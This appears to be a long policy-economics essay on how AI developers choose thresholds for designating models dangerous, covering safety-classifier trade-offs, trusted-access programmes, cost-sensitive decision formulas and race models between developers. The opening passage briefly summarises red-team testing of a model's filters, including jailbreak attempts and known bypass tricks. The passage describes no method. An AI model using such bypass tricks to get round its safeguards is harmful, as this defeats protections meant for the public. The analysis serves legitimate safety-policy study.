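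Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for Fable 5, because the company didn't give the miss rate in either its launch announcement or its August update. The August post says only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful questions and on research that could be used for harm. The launch announcement gave more detail on cybersecurity. Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's single harmful requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known tricks for getting around filters. In 1,000 hours of paid attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on every kind of request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic may have good reasons not to tell would-be attackers how often they would succeed. But because it published an 85% fall in false positives and no figure for false negatives,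 readers can see only the side of the trade-off that customers notice.

### Patients and other people who never see a block

Most users lose a few minutes or get a slightly worse answer from a fallback, but a professional biologist can lose access to the best model for the whole working day. Some of that loss passes to people who will never use the model.

Anthropic reported at launch that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein experts. Suppose those parts normally take one year of a ten-year project. At ten times the speed, they take about five weeks, and the drug arrives nearly 11 months earlier. If the drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a researcher's being unable to use the model at all would mean roughly 900 fewer lives saved. That is an upper limit for the example, since most projects fail, the slowest stages are usually trials in people, and a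 researcher who falls back to a good second model keeps much of the gain. Even so, delaying one successful drug could do more harm than irritating a great many users.

The patients in this example will never complain to Anthropic, because nobody can tell them which drug was delayed. The developer loses the researcher's subscription, which might be worth a few thousand dollars, but doesn't bear the patients' loss of health, which could be worth millions. In the table above, the row for the customer who goes without represents the largest loss to society, but it leaves out everyone who would have benefited from the customer's work.

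### Who gets trusted access

Developers try to reduce these losses by lifting some restrictions for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was an early example in cybersecurity. In April the company opened Mythos Preview, a model it wouldn't release to the public, to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

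Since October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks and the tools for them, and Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid subscription and a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and should get an answer within about two days.

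The requirements are much stricter after that. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and a recent example of client work. Reviews should take two weeks but currently take longer. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly examine each organisation.

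Access came more slowly in biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it promised access for some researchers "in the coming weeks", and it announced the first participants 11 weeks later. OpenAI's programme is for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety, security controls and intended use among the factors the company considers. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

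These checks are a reasonable way to keep out impostors, but they measure how established an applicant is as well as how trustworthy. An independent biologist has no institution to sign OpenAI's service agreement. A small college may do safe work but have no account representative. A two-person security firm founded last spring would fail Anthropic's test for Red Team Access unless it had a recognised credential, however skilled its founders were.

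Foreign users face additional barriers. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to US organisations, although Anthropic was working with the government to widen access. Anthropic said in October that it also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. These criteria could count against an honest laboratory because of its location. Techzine reported that the US export-control order in June went further and barred foreign users from both new models, and that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not immediately tell which users were foreign.

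Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* names volunteer software maintainers as a priority, but they qualify for no level of access higher than Defense Access. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of code that thousands of companies rely on has to learn that the programme exists, pay for a subscription and meet its security rules, all to protect other people's systems for free. If the volunteer doesn't do this, the companies that depend on the code bear most of the loss.

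Trusted access also creates its own false negatives. A well-credentialed employee can have bad intentions, and thieves can steal an approved account. Anthropic tries to limit that damage by restricting long-lived passwords for software and requiring members to let it retain data. These rules also add to the burden on honest applicants.

### Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

Many security professionals think that restrictions on cyber work hinder defenders more than criminals. In their view, defenders obey the rules, give their real names and wait for approval, while criminals can use stolen accounts, disguise their requests or run an open model that has no filter. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when commercial models blocked its analysis of the break-in.

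Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" and that defenders need the most powerful tools. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that the company also expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, any advantage from keeping such a model away from attackers would be temporary.

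The reply is that a temporary advantage is worth having if defenders use it. Before the public could use any model like it, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while the software's owners were still repairing them. To preserve this advantage, filters only have to make the best model slower or more expensive to misuse than whatever else criminals can get, even if some criminals still get through.

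Anthropic says the bottleneck for defenders is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that models find. If that's right, giving every defender a better flaw-finder would mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws, and an attacker needs only one of those. Defenders can also do a lot with weaker tools. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs, helped users patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks while running on the publicly available Opus 4.8.

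Claude Security's later move to Mythos 5 points to a compromise. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, users see the flaw and a proposed repair, but the product won't carry out an attack, and a person has to approve each change. This gives defenders much of the benefit of the strongest model without giving everyone who signs up its full abilities. But defenders sometimes need a working attack to confirm that a flaw is real, check that a repair works or test a company's defences, and the compromise doesn't help them then.

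The argument against restrictions is strongest when attackers already have a model about as good as the restricted one and defenders have no other way to do the blocked task. It is much weaker when the restricted model is well ahead of the alternatives and vetted defenders already have it. If a model is classified as dangerous but couldn't help an attacker, there is no case for restricting it, because blocking it gives defenders no head start and denies them whatever modest help it could have offered.

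### An invented case: a flaw in common web software

Both sides of this argument can be right about the same flaw at different times. Suppose a researcher asks an AI model to audit a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and the model finds a critical flaw. The language's maintainers release a fix, which the owners of those websites then have to install.

The argument against restrictions is stronger during the search for flaws. A filter that stopped the researcher from auditing code could have left the flaw for a criminal to find. Nobody would have noticed this loss, because a discovery that a filter prevents is never reported.

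Once the repair is public, anyone can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and write an attack on sites that haven't updated. Most website owners can then protect themselves by installing the update, without a powerful AI model, and anything that slows the attackers gives them more time to do it.

Suppose that each day, half of the sites still exposed install the update. A criminal who gets a working attack from an AI model after one day can use it against half of all sites, while one delayed by a filter until the end of the fourth day can use it against only about 6%. But the filter doesn't help if the criminal can get the same attack just as quickly from an open model.

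This example supports Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1, which lets anyone search for flaws but allows only vetted users to write attacks. Blocking the search for flaws as well would hinder the audit, and letting everyone write attacks would help attackers in the days when many sites were still exposed. Even the narrower filter could delay a maintainer, who might need a working attack to check that the repair holds. A maintainer who had not already joined the access programme would probably wait about two days for approval.

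## The private threshold and the socially optimal threshold

A developer rarely knows whether a model is dangerous, so it has to choose a decision threshold, the probability of danger at which it designates the model. The best threshold for society depends on how the loss from over-designation compares with the loss from a missed capability. The developer's share of one loss differs from its share of the other, so its own best threshold usually differs from society's.

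### Deriving the decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. Let F be society's loss from designating a harmless model, and M the extra loss from failing to designate a dangerous one. Designating the model risks a needless designation, with an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Not designating it risks a missed capability, with an expected loss of pM. Designation is the better choice when

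pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

The decision threshold is 10% if a missed capability is nine times as costly as a needless designation, and 50% if the two are equally costly.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for any yes-or-no prediction. Under it, acting as if something is true can be right even when it probably isn't. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, and a developer can designate a model that is most likely harmless.

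Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting M for B and F for H gives F/(F + M).

M has to be the *extra* loss because a dangerous model causes some loss even when the developer designates it. A medical example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a disease that doctors detect and treat, 5 to an unneeded intervention and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. M is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

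It is easy to miscalculate F and M by treating correct decisions as free. Elkan found this mistake in a well-known bank loan dataset, which assigned a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Similarly, suppose delaying a release costs society $1 billion whether or not the model is dangerous, and a missed capability would do $51 billion of damage that safeguards would prevent. Then F is $1 billion, and M is $50 billion because designating the dangerous model would also have cost $1 billion.

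M must also allow for the chance that nobody exploits the capability, so a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster adds $50 billion to M. p must remain the probability that the model *has* the capability. If a developer instead used the probability that the model causes a disaster, it would count the 5% twice and badly understate the danger. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar error in medicine, when doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent.

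### How it differs from a capability threshold and from accuracy

A capability threshold is a level of capability, and a decision threshold is how likely a developer must think it is that a model has reached that level before treating the model as having reached it. Two companies could adopt the same capability threshold, agree that a model has a 10% chance of having crossed it, and still make opposite decisions because their decision thresholds differ.

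Moving the decision threshold trades one kind of error for the other but doesn't change the tests' accuracy, meaning how well they tell dangerous models from harmless ones. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts on a 5% chance of cancer might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and raise a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting on a 2% chance might catch 95 cancers but raise 50 false alarms, with no change in how well the radiologist reads the scans.

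Swets and colleagues also give a formula for how strong the evidence needs to be, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the test results if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is harmless. In the notation used here, the developer should designate when the likelihood ratio exceeds

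(1 − p₀)/p₀ × F/M,

where p₀ is the probability of danger before testing. If p₀ is 10% and M is 50 times F, the required ratio is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18. The developer should then designate the model unless the results are at least 5.6 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. That is close to a rule that puts the burden of proof on showing safety, and it follows from the costs alone.

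### The developer's own threshold

Now let b be the developer's internalised share of F, meaning its own loss from a needless designation divided by society's. Let a be its internalised share of M. A developer that considers only its own losses compares (1 − p)bF with paM, so its decision threshold is

bF/(bF + aM).

The developer's threshold, bF/(bF + aM), is higher than the socially optimal threshold, F/(F + M), exactly when b is greater than a. (Cross-multiplying gives b(F + M) > bF + aM, and the bF terms cancel.) In that case the developer is too lenient and fails to designate some models that society would want designated. If a is greater than b, the developer is too strict. If the shares are equal, the developer makes the right decision however small they are, so a company that bears 1% of each loss has the same threshold as one that bears all of both.

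Designation is socially optimal when the odds of danger exceed F/M, but the developer designates only when they exceed F/M multiplied by b/a. For a developer with a b of 0.8 and an a of 0.02, the threshold odds are therefore 40 times the socially optimal level.

Many discussions of AI incentives cover only a. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, argues that companies have too little reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and notes that many potential harms fall on third parties. Those are good reasons to expect a to be low, but they don't show that developers designate too few models, because b could be even lower.

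The share a can be low even when the harm falls on paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. A safer model is worth more to the agencies because they bear the cost of a chatbot's bad advice. But they bargain over the fee, so the AI company captures only part of that value. If spending $10 million on safety would save its customers $15 million but raise its fees by only $6 million, the company won't spend the money. The model covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and it counts harm only when it reaches the businesses as penalties or lost reputation. Since victims of an attack pay no fees, a is probably lower for the harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

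### Why b can be greater than 1

The share b can exceed 1 when customers switch to rivals. In the earlier example of a customer who moved to a slightly worse rival, the developer lost $600,000 and society lost only $200,000, so b equals 3.

Economists have studied the same effect in market entry. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* that if a new firm causes existing firms to produce less, entering the market is worth more to that firm than to society, because part of its profit comes at their expense. A developer that delays a release gives up the profit it would have taken from its rivals, and they keep it. The effect should be strongest when the models are nearly interchangeable. If the delayed model can do something that no other model can, users lose more by waiting, so F is larger and b is smaller.

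If b is greater than 1, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes is still too lenient. Suppose a needless designation costs the developer $1.5 billion in profit, of which rivals gain $900 million, and costs users $400 million. Society loses $1 billion, so b is 1.5. If M is $50 billion and the developer is liable for all of it, the developer's threshold is 1.5/51.5, or 2.9%, while society's is 2.0%. That gap is small, and in cases like this most of a developer's excess leniency comes from a low value of a.

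### Two worked examples

In the first example, a developer has a new flagship model that might help someone build a biological weapon. A needless designation would cost society $1 billion, of which the developer would bear $0.8 billion in delayed sales and other costs. A missed capability would cost an extra $50 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion, because most of the harm would fall on people who could never recover their losses from the developer.

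In the second example, fallback to an older model lets the developer keep nearly all its customers. It bears only $0.1 billion of the $1 billion loss from a needless designation, and users bear the rest. The danger is also smaller and easier to trace. A missed capability would cost an extra $2 billion, and the developer would bear $1 billion of that through compensation and lost trust.

| | Flagship model, widespread harm | Fallback model, traceable harm |
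| --- | --- | --- |
| Society's loss from a needless designation (F) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer's part of it | $0.8 billion (b = 0.8) | $0.1 billion (b = 0.1) |
| Society's extra loss from a missed capability (M) | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| Developer's part of it | $1 billion (a = 0.02) | $1 billion (a = 0.5) |
| Socially optimal threshold | 1/51, about 2% | 1/3, about 33% |
| Developer's threshold | 0.8/1.8, about 44% | 0.1/1.1, about 9% |

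Suppose tests suggest that the flagship model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Leaving it undesignated has an expected cost to society of $5 billion, while designating it has an expected cost of $0.9 billion. The developer's own expected cost is $0.1 billion if it leaves the model undesignated and $0.72 billion if it designates it, so it does not designate the model. This saves the developer $0.62 billion on average but leaves society as a whole $4.1 billion worse off on average.

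With the fallback model, the developer is too strict. If the chance of danger is 20%, the expected cost to society is $0.8 billion if the developer designates the model and $0.4 billion if it doesn't. The developer's own shares of those costs are $0.08 billion and $0.2 billion, so it designates the model. It has little reason to avoid over-designation, since its users would bear 90% of the loss.

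These figures are invented, but they illustrate when incentives matter. The developer and society disagree about the flagship model only when the chance of danger is between 2% and 44%, so better tests can prevent bad decisions without changing anyone's incentives. A perfect test would put every model's chance of danger at 0% or 100%, and the developer would then make the right decision even though it bears only 2% of the harm.

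The formula applies only if a developer would rather designate a model it knows to be dangerous than release it undesignated. If designation would cost the developer $0.8 billion and releasing the dangerous model would cost it only $0.5 billion, it would do better never to designate the model, however strong the evidence, and better testing would not change that. Elkan describes the equivalent case for predictions, in which one label always leads to the smaller loss and the best policy is to use it every time.

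The size of the harm, M, affects whether a developer is too lenient or too strict only indirectly, since M cancels out of the comparison between b and a. Because a company's losses have a ceiling, a larger M can reduce a, the share of the harm the developer bears. If the damage from the flagship model rose from $50 billion to $500 billion and the developer could still lose only $1 billion, a would fall from 2% to 0.2%. Society's threshold would drop to about 0.2%, while the developer's would stay at 44%. In the second example, if M rose to $20 billion while the developer's part remained $1 billion, a would fall to 5%, below b, and the developer would go from too strict to too lenient.

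### A model of AI deployment and cyber risk

Choi (2026) derives a similar gap between private and social choices in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*. Choi models how widely firms such as banks and hospitals choose to use AI, rather than whether developers choose to designate a model.

A firm in Choi's model chooses its level of deployment, α, and its spending on security, d. Wider deployment makes the firm more productive, with diminishing returns, but it also gives attackers more ways in. An attack succeeds with probability α/(α + d) and then costs the firm λαθ, where θ is the capability of the AI and λ measures how costly breaches are. The firm maximises

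(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d,

where μ measures how ready the organisation is to make good use of AI.

Choi's key assumption is that damage grows with capability, because firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act while their controls on that access lag behind. Choi doesn't claim that more capable software is inherently more dangerous to its owner. In a firm with good controls, the link between capability and damage weakens or disappears.

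Choi then assumes that a breach also harms outsiders, such as customers and business partners, so that the total damage is (1 + e) times the firm's own. The firm therefore bears 1/(1 + e) of the harm. A social planner would solve the same problem with λ replaced by (1 + e)λ. Once breaches do enough damage to justify spending on security, the firm deploys θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), and the planner would choose θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + e)λθ), or zero if that is negative.

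Choi illustrates this with several industries, using IBM's figures on the average cost of a data breach to set λ. For financial services, λ is 1.25. With θ and μ both set at 2 and outsiders bearing half the damage (e = 1), the firm deploys 1.84 units, compared with 4 if there were no cyber risk and 0.53 under the planner's formula. The planner would also spend about twice as much on security for each unit deployed, so the firm deploys too much and spends too little on protecting each unit.

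A regulator that could limit deployment but not dictate security spending would allow even less deployment, 0.26, because it has to compensate for poor security. For healthcare, where Choi sets λ at 2 and e at 1.5, this regulator would allow no deployment, while the firm would choose 1 unit.

In the model, a more capable AI can lead a firm to deploy less when breaches are costly, because the expected damage and the cost of security rise faster than productivity. Harm to outsiders widens the range in which society would want such a reduction. For the financial firm above, improving the AI from θ = 2 to θ = 2.2 increases the firm's deployment slightly, to 1.88, but reduces the planner's to 0.51.

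Choi's result is weaker evidence about developers than it may seem, because the model's assumptions lead almost automatically to too much deployment. The firm receives the whole benefit of deployment, so b is 1, and any harm to outsiders makes a less than 1. If patients or customers shared the benefits, the model could produce too little deployment instead. It also considers one firm at a time, with attackers who don't adapt, and Choi's values for e are illustrations rather than estimates. The model mainly adds a point about security spending to the simple formula. A developer with a low a has a weak incentive both to designate a dangerous model and to pay for good safeguards once it has done so.

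### Unknown probabilities and enormous harms

The probability that a model is dangerous depends on both its test scores and the base rate, which is how common dangerous models are. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that, for scientific evidence in general, people's values alone can't determine how much evidence they should demand, because the answer also depends on the base rate. For biological weapons, any estimate of the base rate is close to guesswork. Few models have come near the capability thresholds, and even for Claude Opus 4 it remains unclear whether the designation was correct.

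A rough range is often enough, though. If careful people estimate the flagship model's chance of being dangerous at between 5% and 30%, every estimate is above society's threshold of 2% and below the developer's threshold of 44%, so a more exact figure would change neither decision. The range is a problem only when it includes the threshold, as a range of 1% to 10% would for society. Anyone who wants to minimise expected loss then has to settle on a best estimate, however uncertain.

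An alternative is to ignore probabilities and avoid the worse error. Even the self-interested developer would then designate the flagship model, because it would lose $1 billion from a missed capability but $0.8 billion from a needless designation. But this rule also requires designating every model with the same stakes, including one that has easily passed every safety test.

The formula also stops helping to distinguish between models when M is very large. If M were infinite, the decision threshold would be zero, and society would have to designate any model with even the slightest chance of being dangerous. A finite but enormous M has nearly the same effect. If F is $1 billion and M is $100 trillion, the threshold is about one in 100,000. No current test could show that a capable model's chance of being dangerous is lower than that, so society would have to designate every capable model.

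M counts only the harm that designation would prevent, so it can be small even when the possible disaster is enormous, for example if an attacker could easily get the same help from a textbook. F can also include rare but very large losses, such as a delay to research that would have helped to stop a natural pandemic. A huge M alone therefore doesn't justify designating nearly every capable model. But if M is enormous and F is not, that policy is reasonable, and people who dislike it need to dispute the estimates rather than the formula.

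### More than two levels of safeguards

Developers usually have more than two options. They can add light or heavy safeguards, release a model to a few users first, or run more tests. The formula still applies if each step up counts as a separate decision. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds at once when the possible responses range from mild to severe.

Suppose a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage without safeguards. Light safeguards cost $0.2 billion and would prevent $30 billion of that damage. Heavy safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent all $50 billion. Since these costs arise whether or not the model is dangerous, each step up in safeguards is worth taking when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds the step's added cost divided by the additional harm it would prevent.

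For society, light safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.2/30, or about 0.7%, and moving up to heavy ones is worthwhile above 0.8/20, or 4%. A developer that bears 80% of the costs and 2% of the harm would add light safeguards only above about 27%. It would never move up to heavy ones, because even if the model were certain to be dangerous, that step would cost the developer $640 million and save it at most $400 million. Graded safeguards are still an improvement, because a self-interested developer is willing to add cheap ones in some cases, but they don't remove the gap between its choice and society's.

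Gathering more evidence is another option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The test is worth its risks only when the probability of disease lies between them. By the same reasoning, a low a also weakens the incentive to test. For the flagship model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, a perfect test would save society an expected $0.9 billion, the cost of designating the model without testing it. It would save the developer only $0.1 billion, its expected loss from releasing the model. The developer would therefore not pay for a $200 million test, even though the test would be worth its cost to society.

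A developer can also give some people access before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a developer that can release a model to everyone, withhold it, or give it to defenders first. Attackers and defenders then race to exploit or repair software flaws. Defenders have more to do because they must test a repair, ship it and wait for people to install it. Giving both sides a better model therefore led to more attacks and left defenders barely better off, while a head start helped defenders a lot.

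Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is about 168 days, which would reduce the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the estimates of what each model can do came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The finding that some head start is best is more robust. It held in at least 80% of the runs in which the researchers varied those estimates, for each of the four model upgrades they studied.

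### Developers who care about more than profit

The private threshold describes a company that considers only its own losses, but some developers clearly care about other people too. Landolt and colleagues model such a developer, which values the defenders' welfare in full and subtracts its own cost of delay. Without that concern, the developer would consider only the cost of delay and release the model to everyone immediately.

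Even a modest concern for others can greatly lower a developer's threshold when a missed capability harms them far more than a needless designation does. Suppose the flagship developer treats each dollar that other people lose as worth 20 cents of its own. Its loss from a needless designation rises from $0.8 billion to $0.84 billion. Its loss from a missed capability rises from $1 billion to $10.8 billion, because other people would bear $49 billion of the harm. Its threshold falls from 44% to about 7%, so it now designates the model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. At 10 cents on the dollar, the threshold would be about 12%, and the developer still would not designate the model.

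Good intentions can also raise the threshold. Suppose the same developer believes that staying ahead of less careful rivals is worth $5 billion to the world, and that a needless designation would end that lead. If it counts this value at 20 cents on the dollar, its loss from over-designation grows by $1 billion. The threshold rises to about 15%, so the developer again leaves the model undesignated. The developer is sincere, but its decision now depends on a belief about its own importance that it has an incentive to hold.

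Medical researchers make a similar adjustment for patients' values. In the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues propose, a patient who weighs the harms of treatment twice as heavily needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. That is reasonable when the patient experiences both the disease and the side effects. But a developer that gives extra weight to its own lost sales is deciding partly on behalf of people who had no say.

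Anthropic designated Opus 4 for stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, which suggests a threshold well below 44%. Concern for the public could explain this decision, but a self-interested company would do the same if it expected the safeguards to cost it little or thought a disaster would destroy it. The formula gives the same low threshold in each case, so the decision alone doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives.

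## Competition and the price of caution

In the main example, a needless designation cost the developer $0.8 billion and a missed capability cost it an extra $1 billion, so it designated only models with more than a 44% chance of being dangerous. Those figures didn't account for close rivals. When customers can get a nearly identical model elsewhere, a developer that holds back loses more, even if society doesn't.

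### How a rival raises the cost of designation

The most direct loss from delaying a model is customers. A developer with no close rival mostly loses the sales it would have made during the delay, and many of those buyers are still waiting when the model comes out. If there is a rival, some buyers sign contracts with it, rebuild their software around its model and never return. Losing customers matters less to a company that has more than it can serve. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because it was short of computing power.

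A delay can also drive away staff and investors. Researchers like to work on the best models, and lenders want to see growth. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blogger who favours a slower pace worries that the leading companies have debts to pay off and valuations to justify. But investors don't always punish caution. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced on 30 November that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and Anthropic also proposed laws that day to slow its rivals.

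A developer that loses its lead can fall further behind, because developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that this has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer (Amodei, 2026). If models improve by 5% a month, a leader that is one month ahead has a model 5% better than its rival's. If they improve by 20% a month, the same one-month lead makes its model 20% better.

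How much of its lead a developer loses depends on what the designation restricts. If it only delays the public release, the developer can still use the model in its own research. Keeping the model out of research sets the developer back further. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of companies waiting 60 days before using each new model for AI research. They estimated that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive only about four months later, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A company that waited alone might fall behind by a similar amount, which could be enough to lose the lead.

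The table adds these losses to the flagship example, using invented figures.

| Source of loss | Added loss | Total loss from a needless designation | Developer's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay and safeguards, with no close rival | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 44% |
| Customers who leave for good | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 64% |
| Staff and investment | $0.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 69% |
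| A lead that compounds | $0.8 billion | $3.0 billion | 75% |

If rivals gain the extra $2.2 billion that the developer loses, society still loses $1 billion and its threshold stays at about 2%. But the developer now leaves a model undesignated even when it thinks the model is more likely than not to be dangerous.

Even 75% may be too low. That figure is based on the assumption that a missed capability costs the developer $1 billion more than a correct designation. This is plausible if rivals' models are also dangerous and face the same delays. But if customers leave after any designation, including a correct one, designating a dangerous model costs the developer $3 billion and releasing it costs $1.8 billion. The developer would then be better off never designating a model, however strong the evidence.

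### Two models of a race

Researchers have long studied this pressure as a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models developers who sacrifice safety because they want to finish first. Each developer chooses only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines the same competition without a formal model.

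*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

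Let α be the rate at which racing increases a firm's own profits, β the rate at which a racing rival reduces them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with "pacing", in which the firms advance no faster than safety research. They ask which pattern is stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the yearly risk is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, there are three cases:

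- When the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- When it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Suppose racing adds 50% a year to a firm's profits, a racing rival subtracts 30%, and slowing down for safety research halves a firm's effect on both its own profits and its rival's. Profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both slow down. Racing together therefore adds an extra 10% a year, so a risk of disaster below 10% a year won't stop it. A firm that slows down alone gives up 25% a year (half of its own 50%), so slowing down against a rival that always races is worthwhile only if the risk is above 25%.

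These are high risks for a company to accept, given that the disaster would wipe out its own profits. The firms in the model ignore everyone else's losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of them. Faster safety research also helps. At 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two cut-offs in the example fall to 4% and 10%.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The middle case is more hopeful because each firm would rather pace if it expects the other to do the same, but neither can bring about that outcome alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns a payoff of 0.3396, compared with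 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep a purely self-interested firm racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In the example above, a firm that can race in private for six months before its rival notices gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the middle case, pacing can last only if firms discover each other's progress quickly enough.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players, which could be countries or companies, can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, each player loses D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

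leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

Both players face the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player will deploy whenever πV exceeds I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player $500 billion. A player would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds about $11 billion. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds $67 billion, and the two players together expect to gain only if it exceeds $122 billion. With a prize of $50 billion, the leader expects to lose $15 billion but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose $50 billion as the follower. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the disaster makes the region larger without making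 either player more cautious.

This result depends on the assumption that someone is about to deploy. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the option of both players waiting while safety research could make the system less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to wait and to respond to each other, and in their model a higher risk does encourage restraint. The two models differ mainly in what a developer expects its rival to do if the developer holds back. Some developers have written this concern into their policies as competitor clauses.

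Tan also shows how good intentions can speed up the race. Suppose a player believes that its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. With the figures above, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by $50 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion cost of deployment. The player would therefore deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. If both players are equally sure that their own system is safer, both will rush to deploy.

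### How misses add up across developers

When several developers have similar models, the public's safety depends on all of them. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of missing the danger, independently of the others. The chance that all five catch it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one misses it is about 41%. To bring that down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its miss rate to about 2%.

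Over-designation doesn't add up in this way, because if one of five developers restricts a harmless model, its customers can go to the other four. An attacker, by contrast, needs only one developer to miss a danger. More competition therefore tends to reduce society's loss from a single needless designation while increasing the developer's loss. In the flagship example, if access to other models cut society's loss from $1 billion to $0.3 billion, society's threshold would fall to about 0.6%, even as the developer's rose to 75%.

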